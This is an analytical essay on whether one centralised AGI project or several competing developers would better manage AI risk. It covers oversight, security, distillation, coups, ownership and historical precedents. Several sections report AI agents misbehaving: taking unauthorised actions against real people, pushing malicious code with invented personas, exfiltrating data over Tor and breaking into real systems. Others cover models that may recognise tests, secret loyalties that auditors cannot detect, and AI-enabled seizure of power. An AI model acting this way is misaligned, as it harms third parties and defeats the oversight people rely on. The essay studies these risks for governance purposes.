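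When models' errors are that similar, consulting several models adds little. If three equally good forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by √((1 + 2r)/3). Averaging reduces the typical error by only 8% when r is 0.77, compared with 32% when r is 0.2, which is within the human range, and 42% when the errors are unrelated.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This avoids counting models as similar just because they both get easy questions right. Agreement was substantially higher between more accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or a base architecture. Separate developers therefore provide some variety in errors, but they may provide less at the frontier, where all the models are highly accurate.

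These tests used questions with known answers, and the forecasting comparison used models that are now old. A model can make the same factual mistakes as a competitor and still be much less likely to deceive people or attack a computer, so evidence about dangerous behaviour is more useful here. AISI obtained some by accident in July.

### Who noticed what Mythos 5 was doing

AISI had asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. They ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

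Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 cases. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI's security staff noticed the agents' misbehaviour on 28 July, when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They ended all the runs within an hour. But the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no system designed to watch the agents while they worked. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task look impossible to solve by the intended route, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

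This detection did not depend on competition between AI companies, since AISI could have tested a single project in the same way if the project had agreed. Competition helped afterwards, because AISI could compare models on the same task. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). With results from Mythos 5 alone, it would have been harder to judge how much AISI's test contributed to these actions.

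The gap between the two models isn't precise, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. A fault in one copy of a model can therefore help other copies misbehave.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. This fits the middle row of the table better than either extreme, since developers seem to share the weakness to different degrees.

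Anthropic investigated separately and also considered the behaviour severe, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. Both investigations found that newer models behaved better. But Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). That disagreement matters for safety, and the public might never have learned of it if Anthropic had investigated alone.

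Outside review helped Anthropic find a break-in by Claude that its own search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of about 141,000 records of its models' work, which found three cases of Claude breaking into real computer systems during tests. In August, while gathering records for METR, an outside reviewer, staff discovered a set that the search had left out, and it contained a fourth case. They then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

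For that larger search, Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million records that an initial scan had selected. Using a model is probably the only practical way to check so many, but a model from the same developer is more likely to share the blind spots of the one it is checking. Today, Anthropic could ask a competitor to repeat the search with a different model. A single project would have to keep several independently trained models to get a similar check.

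All four break-ins occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it. If several developers used the same supplier, one mistake could affect them all, so there may be fewer independent safeguards than developers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An AI developer's employees often know about a problem before any outsider does. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

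Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals might have discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle this from the two statements. A company can have a legitimate reason to protect sensitive information and still frighten employees who have safety concerns. To judge the case, someone independent would need to see what the researchers shared, what the rules allowed and how OpenAI treated other people who broke them.

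The dispute is evidence against relying on competition to protect critics, since OpenAI has plenty of competitors. But competitors give a dismissed researcher somewhere else to work. In a single global project, dismissal could end someone's career in frontier AI, and the evidence behind their concerns might be a state secret. Employees would have more reason to keep quiet unless they could appeal to someone their managers didn't control.

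### Secrecy and the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project shows how little oversight a secret government programme may receive. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that they had very little information about it. Vice President Harry Truman learned about the project only after President Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945. Within four months, Truman had to decide whether to use the bomb.

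The Manhattan Project's secrecy was more effective against some of the officials who might have overseen it than against foreign spies. Soviet intelligence was receiving information from inside the project while Truman, as vice president, knew almost nothing about it. A secret AI project could have the same problem, and oversight could be even harder because dangerous events could happen during training, before the project's leaders had a finished product to show.

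Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that much of the project's haste came from inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. They had accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. Scientists who opposed using the bomb on Japan wrote petitions, but the four physicists who formally advised the government's committee had no vote. Experts were present throughout but lacked the power to stop the work.

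Managers of a large AI project would also be tempted to hide errors, because a failure could discredit the programme and every government that supported it. Private companies have reasons for secrecy too, such as the fear of lawsuits, lost customers and a falling share price, but one company can gain by exposing another's failure. A single project would have no competitor to do this, so it would need inspectors whose careers didn't suffer when they found problems.

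### Seven safety features for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance about how to make a US government AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether such a project should exist. The proposal has seven features:

1. Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after large increases in effective compute, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. Staff can take disagreements to an expert panel, with someone else representing them if they want to stay anonymous.
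2. Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run immediately, but longer pauses need approval from more senior people. Teams must present evidence that it is safe to continue before each major stage.
3. A civilian board of technical experts approves larger training runs and certain uses of new models inside the project. Congress gives the board legal power to refuse.
4. Auditors check whether the project is following its rules, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
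5. An intelligence office tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises, including a coup attempt from inside the project. It is separate from the developers, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.
6. A separate group develops ways to verify international limits on AI.
7. A plan approved by the board limits how much authority the project gives to AI systems that do research, and how much they may speed up the work.

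Some of these ideas have good precedents. Toyota lets anyone on a production line stop it over a safety or quality problem. In 1959, the US government set up an emergency intelligence channel that, in its first year, cut the time urgent news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The seventh feature addresses a problem those precedents don't have. If AI systems made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. A project with 100 full-time reviewers would need 3,000, and it couldn't recruit that many experts quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes a fixed limit on the speed-up.

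The main weakness is that the board would have to rely on tests that don't yet work well enough. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can produce a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and that some models can recognise tests and hide what they can do. If the board followed its rules strictly, it would often have to stop development. An American project that still feared China might accept inconclusive evidence instead, though a global project without rivals would have less reason to.

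Legal protection for staff is also uncertain. An existing law covers contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", but a researcher may have good reason to worry about an AI model long before they can prove such a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. If any employee could stop a training run, a saboteur could abuse that power, but requiring approval for pauses longer than an hour would limit the damage.

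The proposal doesn't try to solve power concentration. Under the governance models it recommends, the president would nominate the board, subject to Senate approval, and could also order training to stop. The board would judge technical safety but wouldn't decide how the government used its AI. If a president ignored the board, Congress and the courts might object, but there would be no other American developer. An international version would also need a treaty, because Congress couldn't make a board's decisions binding on other governments.

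Most of the seven features would also work in separate companies. Each company could give employees the power to stop training and have independent panels hear their complaints. The White House Accord already includes internal checks, outside audits and board committees. Centralisation mainly helps with the rule for when to pause, because a single project can adopt strict limits without worrying that a domestic competitor has looser ones. A law that set the same limits for every company would provide much of the same benefit.

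### Stealing the weights

Good oversight could still fail to prevent a catastrophe if someone stole the model. RAND defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and people inside the organisation |
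| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached SL3, and that companies might need help from intelligence agencies to reach the top two levels. A government could give that help more easily to one project than to ten. But it could also set strict standards for several companies, and Forethought thinks the prospect of huge profits might persuade them to pay for the necessary security. With several companies, though, a thief needs to succeed only against the least secure one that has a sufficiently capable model.

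Merging companies would remove some ways for attackers to get in, such as through duplicate security systems. Other weaknesses increase with the number of staff and buildings. Suppose, for illustration, that each project's systems offer attackers ten ways in and every thousand employees add five more. Three companies with 2,000 employees each would have 60 ways in total, while a merged project with all 6,000 employees would have 40. If the merged project grew beyond 10,000 employees, it would have more than 60 and be easier to attack than the three companies were.

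A merged project would also be a more valuable target, so serious attacks might start before its defences were ready. Forethought therefore thinks a merger of Western projects would do more to keep models from criminals and weaker states than from China. Better security might stop a criminal group from stealing the weights, but China has the resources to keep trying and would have a stronger motive.

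An international project's staff might come from nearly 200 countries, and Bostrom worries that some might have diplomatic protection, which would make it harder to investigate or punish spying. He thinks even a broad group of allies would find security daunting. Staff from MacAskill's nine founding countries would be easier to vet than staff from 200, but a single spy with enough access could still compromise the project.

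Oversight conflicts with security because every extra inspector makes it more likely that someone will notice wrongdoing, but also that someone will steal the model. The project could reduce the conflict by letting inspectors read records and test models on its own computers without letting them copy the weights. The inspectors would then have to trust that the project was showing them the real model and all the relevant records.

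Physically isolating the data centres would also make it harder for foreign governments to control them. Hastings-Woodhouse would disconnect them from outside networks for security, so even the president could stop training only by contacting someone at the site. Such a data centre couldn't receive the regular signed messages in Bostrom's plan, and foreign governments couldn't switch it off remotely. Those governments would need their own people inside the building, who would also be a security risk.

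### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a project protected its model's weights perfectly, another developer could still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. The developer would send the model large numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers.

On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique.

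It is unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a project that relied on a long lead to give it time to pause could lose part of that lead by selling its best models.

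A single project would have some advantages in stopping distillation. It could look for suspicious patterns across all its customers, and a company it banned couldn't turn to another frontier developer. Today, a distiller that Anthropic blocks may still be able to use OpenAI's models. But separate companies could share information about suspicious accounts, so these advantages don't require a merger.

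The surest defence would be to keep the best models away from the public. A single project could do that more easily than companies that need customers, but outside researchers would then find it harder to test the models for faults. Distillation could also weaken the ban on training elsewhere, because a developer that trained on the answers of the project's models might build a dangerous model with less compute than the project used, and perhaps stay below the legal threshold.

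## Monopoly, seizure of power and access to AI

A single project that kept its best models from the public would make those models harder to copy, but the people running it would have abilities that nobody else could buy. They could overcharge for AI or ration it, as other monopolies do. They could gain too much influence over a government, or give a ruling party an unfair advantage, even while elections and courts continued. A small group could also use the AI to take over a country and stay in power.

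These harms need different remedies. A price cap might deal with overcharging, but people planning a coup would have little reason to overcharge anyone.

### Paying more or going without

Suppose that 100 million people would use an AI service if it were free, that each extra dollar on the monthly price drives away a million of them, and that serving each customer costs $10 a month. If competition pushed the price down to $10, 90 million people would subscribe. A monopoly would make the most profit by charging $55, and only 45 million would subscribe.

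A public project could choose to charge $10, and a regulator could force a private one to do the same. Neither step would help if the project refused to sell its best system. A company that holds back a strong model today may lose customers to a rival. In their paper for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson consider this a very strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. The future systems they have in mind could improve people's lives far more than today's chatbots, so people without access would be much weaker than the project.

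Competition doesn't guarantee equal access either, as OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 showed.

Low prices also wouldn't stop a monopoly from gaining political power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) says the Roosevelt administration saw antitrust law as a way to limit private power as well as to make markets efficient. The administration wanted to keep companies from gaining almost governmental control over essential infrastructure.

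### Influence over government

Democracies now erode more often because elected leaders expand their own powers than because of coups, according to research cited in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026). Digital surveillance and control of information help such leaders suppress opposition.

A merger would probably bring AI development closer to the country's leader. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government has limited attention to give AI projects, and only one president. With fewer projects, each is likely to work more closely with the government, and it becomes harder for either to act independently. If the president denied the opposition access to the only project's models, the opposition would have no other frontier developer to turn to.

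A project could also influence voters through its models' answers. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that some AI systems downplay controversies about their own creators. Today, anyone who suspects this can ask another company's model the same question.

An international project would depend less on one president, but its staff might still avoid embarrassing the governments that paid for it. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would make most everyday decisions, so American politics would still have the most influence on the project.

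### How a few people could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs, it could be secretly loyal to the plotters, or the plotters could have much better AI than anyone else.

A coup has always required help from soldiers and officials, who may refuse. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research suggesting that military units are more likely to comply when they see signs that the plotters are in control and have support. If AI systems did the work of these soldiers and officials and obeyed a single leader, plotters wouldn't need to persuade anyone.

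AI developers are already handing much of their own work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the broad direction and make the major decisions about training and release. But Anthropic's figures imply that its staff read at most about one in a million records of its agents' work. Executives with a secret plan would need fewer engineers to carry it out, and fewer employees would be able to notice it.

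Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about AI agents with harmful aims of their own, not about executives. They blame competition for much of the speed of AI development, because a company that waits for people to check each step falls behind. Frontier companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. A single project without rivals could keep more people involved, though leaders who wanted to seize power would have good reason not to.

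Plotters with much better AI than the authorities could also use it to plan, hack computer systems or develop weapons. If several developers had similar systems, the authorities could get help from developers not involved in the plot. Some governments already divide their armed forces among separate organisations to make a coup harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that a similar division of AI helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. If the army, the police and the courts all relied on one project's AI, their formal independence might offer little protection.

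### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal AI model as one that serves a particular person, company or state without its users, operators or auditors knowing. Secret loyalty is broader than a backdoor, which makes a model do something hidden only when a specific trigger appears. A secretly loyal model would look for opportunities to help whomever it serves.

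*A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a mild, possibly accidental example of a secret loyalty. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 sometimes checked what Elon Musk had said about a politically sensitive topic before it answered a question on it. xAI acknowledged this but said it was unintended and came from the model's information about its own origins.

The same research agenda reports that Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models to favour someone under particular conditions. Auditors who could only question the models, which is a realistic level of access, couldn't distinguish them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what it was. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes another test, in which auditors found a planted goal only if they had the model's weights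 and training data.

These results weaken the argument that rivals would expose a secret loyalty. Hadshar and Davidson are right that competitors have the skill and a motive, but competitors normally have no more access than any other customer. A single project that gave independent inspectors its weights and training data could be easier to check than today's companies, although a merger could leave too few independent experts to do the checking.

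A secret loyalty could also spread to later models. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI agents with harmful aims could pass them on by tampering with their successors' training. A secretly loyal agent could pass on its loyalty in the same way. If a single project used each model to build the next, every frontier model might end up with the same loyalty. With separate developers, the others' models might not have it, unless they had been trained on the secretly loyal model's answers.

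### When a project becomes the government

Forethought argues that the board of the first AGI project could become a world government without a coup, by controlling the AI. MacAskill and Hadshar think a project with superintelligence might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The project could give power back, for instance by publishing its model weights, but it would decide whether to do so.

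The argument assumes that people can make the AI follow their instructions, because otherwise the AI itself might take over. It also assumes that progress is too fast for other countries to react in time, continues well beyond AGI, and relies mostly on the project's own resources. If the project kept needing new chips from abroad, for example, its suppliers could still demand a say.

Nobody knows whether progress will be that fast. In another outcome MacAskill and Hadshar consider, bottlenecks slow AI down, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. MacAskill's growing doubts about very rapid progress also weaken this argument.

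MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is less likely than a government-led project to become a world government, because the company's government starts with far more military power and can monitor the company or take it over. They still prefer a government project, because corporate governance was not designed to control political power. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders or ignore them all.

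They also prefer several governments to one. Adding governments strengthens the checks inside a project, but it also makes the project harder for outsiders to stop. Other countries might force a single government to share its model by threatening war or refusing to supply chip-making equipment. A consortium that included the supplier countries would have more military power and less to fear from a boycott.

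A survey of 24 countries gives MacAskill and Hadshar some support for starting with democracies. It found that 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. But 31% is still high enough to make it risky to assume that every founder will remain a democracy.

The project would also need voting rules that could last. MacAskill and Hadshar want to fix each country's share of the vote because, after AGI, a country could rapidly increase its population, perhaps with digital citizens, to gain more votes. But fixed shares could become very unfair. If a country with 5% of the votes grew from 5% to 50% of the member countries' total population, each of its citizens would have one-nineteenth as much voting power as a citizen of another member country.

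### Who would own it

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare a US national project with one whose shares anyone can buy. The coefficient is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything.

The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B, where B is the area under a curve showing the combined share of ownership as everyone in the world is added, from the smallest owner to the largest. If the 4.2% of people who are American own the whole project equally, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle of 0.042 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.021, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

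Bostrom's figure for worldwide share ownership is lower, at 0.90 to 0.92. He estimated it by starting with a figure of 0.89 for global wealth and raising it, because people own shares even less equally than other wealth. The richest 1% of Americans, for example, own 54% of publicly traded shares but about 35% of total wealth.

On these figures, open investment is somewhat more equal than an American project, even if every American has an equal stake, but it may not be more equal than an allied project. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have roughly 9% of the world's population, so equal ownership among their citizens would give a coefficient of about 0.91.

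A Gini coefficient for ownership can also be a poor guide to control. Suppose one person owns 51% of a company, 49 others own 1% each, and every share carries one vote. The Gini coefficient among these 50 people is only 0.49, but the largest owner can win every majority vote. Share classes with different voting rights could make ownership an even worse guide to control.

Many people also own shares through funds that cast their votes for them. Bostrom notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about 25% of the votes in the large American companies that make up the S&P 500 index. He compares the fund managers to elected politicians, who also make decisions for other people. But savers can't remove a fund manager the way voters can remove a politician, and can only move their money elsewhere.

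The figure for a national project has a similar problem, because it assumes that citizens really control the project. Bostrom doubts this because AGI could automate policing, propaganda and military work. If a president had sole control, the coefficient for influence would be almost exactly 1, even if the country shared the profits equally.

The calculation also leaves out taxes and prices. Bostrom thinks including them would make his model look better, because many countries could tax shareholders' gains and competition between several AGI companies could pass some of the profits on to customers through lower prices. A national project could also share its profits abroad, but foreigners would have no shares entitling them to the money.

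### Several developers can also concentrate power

A few companies could dominate even without a merger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argued that the cost of computing had already left five companies in control of the main AI models, and that their advantages would eliminate competitors over time. So far, the evidence doesn't fit that prediction well, since about ten companies train large models and the three leaders are close together. But if people needed AI to take part in ordinary life, even ten companies could set the terms for everyone else.

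One developer could also pull ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how an early lead can widen even when everyone follows the same growth path. Suppose one economy is always a year ahead of another. At 10% annual growth, the leader is 10% larger. If growth speeds up until both economies double every year, the leader is twice as large, and if they grow tenfold every year, it is ten times as large. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

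Private owners may answer to fewer people than an international project would. A founder with a controlling share, for example, may answer to almost nobody inside the company. Having more developers also means having more leaders who might try to seize power, so several developers are safer than one only if they can stop most of each other's attempts.

### What 272 experts expected

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own.

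The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm within five years. This meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, such as a global collapse of democracy. They considered a future in which governments and companies took no extra precautions and another in which they took practical, cost-effective ones:

| Risk | No extra precautions | Practical precautions |
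|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

When asked for their three greatest concerns, 23.5% of the experts included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks came higher, at 26.8%.

The experts thought precautions would reduce the risk from competition by about ten percentage points and the risk from centralised power by seven. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits, which makes their power hard to reverse. A supporter of separate developers could therefore argue that the risk from competition looks easier to reduce than the risk from centralised power.

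The difference between the two estimates is too small to conclude much from. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation without extra precautions runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. The experts were not asked whether one project would be safer than several, and they rated only risks in their own areas, so different people may have produced the two estimates.

The 18% figure is not the experts' estimate of the chance of a dictatorship, because the category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a large enough financial loss would count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also point out that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

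### What would enforce the limits?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe. It also argues that concentrated power doesn't necessarily lead to disaster, because people might still be able to correct its abuse. The danger of a single project is that it could become stronger than the people responsible for correcting it.

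Supermajority votes offer limited protection. In MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought, enforcing the project's agreements counts as a major decision, so the United States could veto any enforcement against itself. The treaty could bar an accused member from voting, but someone would still have to make that member comply. Nuclear treaties have the same weakness. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that states with nuclear weapons or a veto in the UN Security Council can protect themselves and their allies from sanctions.

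The other founding states would also have economic and military leverage. MacAskill suggests that they could press the United States to join by threatening to withhold chips and chip-making machines, stop their citizens from working on American AI, close their markets or even attack data centres. Like the threat to leave, these threats would probably be much weaker after AGI, which is when members might have to negotiate the permanent arrangement. They would have advanced AI to advise them by then, but perhaps little leverage.

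Countries outside the project would have even less protection. Under the draft, members would promise not to use AI to violate outsiders' sovereignty, but outsiders would have few ways to enforce that promise against a superintelligence.

Kill switches might still work at that stage if the project couldn't remove or bypass them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that no single government, company or regulator should control such switches, and that every use should leave a record that nobody can secretly alter. Requiring several governments to agree to a shutdown makes a reckless one less likely, but it also makes a coup easier. With nine founders, plotters would have to win over or disable all nine if any one of them could stop the data centres, but only four if six had to agree.

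Someone could also seize the shutdown switches. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns that powerful people or AI systems might capture central enforcement systems and disable them or use them as weapons. A group that controlled the switches could, for example, shut down everyone's AI except its own.

Legal limits on the project, such as a ban on political lobbying, work only if courts can enforce them. MacAskill's draft also requires that the AI not be loyal to any single country or person. An AI that refused to help with a coup could provide some of the protection that soldiers and officials now provide by disobeying orders. That protection could last even after the project became too powerful for its overseers to control, but anyone who controlled the AI's training could remove it or hide an exception. To prevent this, other governments would need inspectors with access to the weights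 and training data, as well as the power to block changes to the AI.

A duty to sell access is easy to evade if customers run the models on the project's computers, because the project can cut them off. If it had to sell the weights of its older models instead, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest, buyers would keep their copies even after the project stopped obeying the law. Those models might be good enough to help the buyers resist, at least until the project's newer systems were too far ahead. But nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous.

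## Could a single project be created and kept single?

Limits on a single project matter only if governments can create one. They would have to found the project and enforce a ban on training frontier AI anywhere else. Governments came closest to attempting this with another technology in 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic work dangerous enough to lead to weapons, starting with the mining of uranium. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. The plan drew on a report by American officials and scientists, who thought inspectors alone couldn't keep national programmes peaceful because peaceful and military work share many steps. If the authority owned every dangerous plant, a country running one of its own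 would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

Under the plan, the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have kept them until the controls were working. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

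An American-led AI project would face the same argument about who goes first, because it would ask China to stop training frontier models while the project carried on. AI is also harder to bring under a single project in one respect, because only one government had the technology in 1946, whereas companies in two rival countries now train large models and earn money from them.

Governments never created the international owner that Baruch wanted, and eventually settled for a common rule on nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries kept their own reactors, promised not to build weapons and accepted inspections. The treaty hasn't stopped every country from building weapons, and nine states now have them, but it has lasted for more than half a century.

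### CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. Each member has one vote on its council, and richer members pay more. Belfield explains that particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so governments pooled their money. The arrangement worked well, and CERN's physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012.

Frontier AI has costs similar to CERN's, but CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. An AI project that published its results would give its methods to everyone it was trying to stop. CERN also never needed a monopoly, because a rival's discovery about particles threatened nobody, and the United States and the Soviet Union built their own accelerators. CERN is good evidence that countries can share expensive equipment, but it provides little evidence about whether they would share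 a weapon or let somebody else have the only one.

### Intelsat

Intelsat had more strategic importance. In 1962, the United States committed itself by law to a global satellite network before discussing it with other countries. According to Forethought, the US government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it expected the telephone company AT&T to build a private monopoly serving rich countries if the government did nothing.

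The founding members signed an interim agreement two years later. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5 points, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. If the members couldn't agree within 60 days on matters such as budgets and launches, 8.5 extra points were enough, and Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share. In practice most decisions were unanimous. COMSAT, a private company that the American government had set up, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites. The network covered the world by 1969.

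The United States got these favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them later. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the US vote at 40%, and COMSAT later lost its role as manager. American negotiators had accepted this in advance because they expected their technological lead to shrink anyway. MacAskill's plan for AGI also postpones the permanent terms, but a country whose lead was growing would have much less reason to keep a promise to renegotiate.

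Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. The interim agreement didn't allow separate regional systems, and the Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. But the Soviet Union had little need for a global network, since most of its long-distance communications were domestic. China has far stronger reasons to want its own AI. Intelsat's near-monopoly also weakened once its members had alternatives, first domestic satellites in the 1970s, then regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001.

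### The Joint Strike Fighter

Belfield thinks the programme that built the F-35 fighter is a better comparison than CERN, because it produced a secret military technology. The United States led it, Lockheed Martin was the main contractor, and allies including Britain, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands joined in one of three tiers, based on how much they paid. A partner's tier affected how much technology it received, which contracts its companies could bid for and how soon it got its aircraft.

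The F-35 fighter programme's membership tiers let countries cooperate without equal access but left the United States in charge. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, even though Turkish companies were making parts for the aircraft. Junior members of an AI project might worry about similar treatment.

The programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns. Belfield puts its initial cost at $400 billion, though that is closer to the cost of developing and buying the whole American fleet than to the cost of research alone. Delays would do more harm to an AI project, because a fighter that arrives years late is still useful, while an AI project that fell years behind would trail the companies it was supposed to replace.

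Unlike CERN, Intelsat and the F-35 programme, the Baruch Plan had to stop a hostile power from building its own version of the technology, and it failed.

### Counting the chips

Enforcing a monopoly on AI might be easier than enforcing one on atomic energy, because so few companies produce advanced chips. Belfield notes that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which every advanced chip would have a unique number and an entry in a registry. Owners would report each sale, and auditors would check at random that chips were at their registered locations.

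A chip could also help verify its own location if an auditor sends it a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the signal has to travel there and back, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. But a slow reply might only mean a slow network, so inspectors would still have to visit.

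Other features would limit what a chip could do:

- Slower connections between chips would make it hard to combine them into a cluster large enough for frontier training.
- A chip could stop working unless it regularly received a signed certificate, so a smuggler's chips would soon be useless.
- Several governments could each hold part of the approval needed to start a large training run, giving every one of them a veto.

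Engineers need years to build such features into chips without making them slow or insecure, and the many chips already in use wouldn't have them. Belfield would therefore start with the registry and audits.

His threat to withhold chips from countries that refuse inspections works only while those countries can't make good chips themselves. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was buying few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to import because it was trying to build its own supply chain, though he thought it was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. These controls may slow Chinese developers now, but they also give China more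 reason to develop factories outside any registry the United States could run, and a worldwide ban would then need China's active help.

### If training gets cheaper or spreads out

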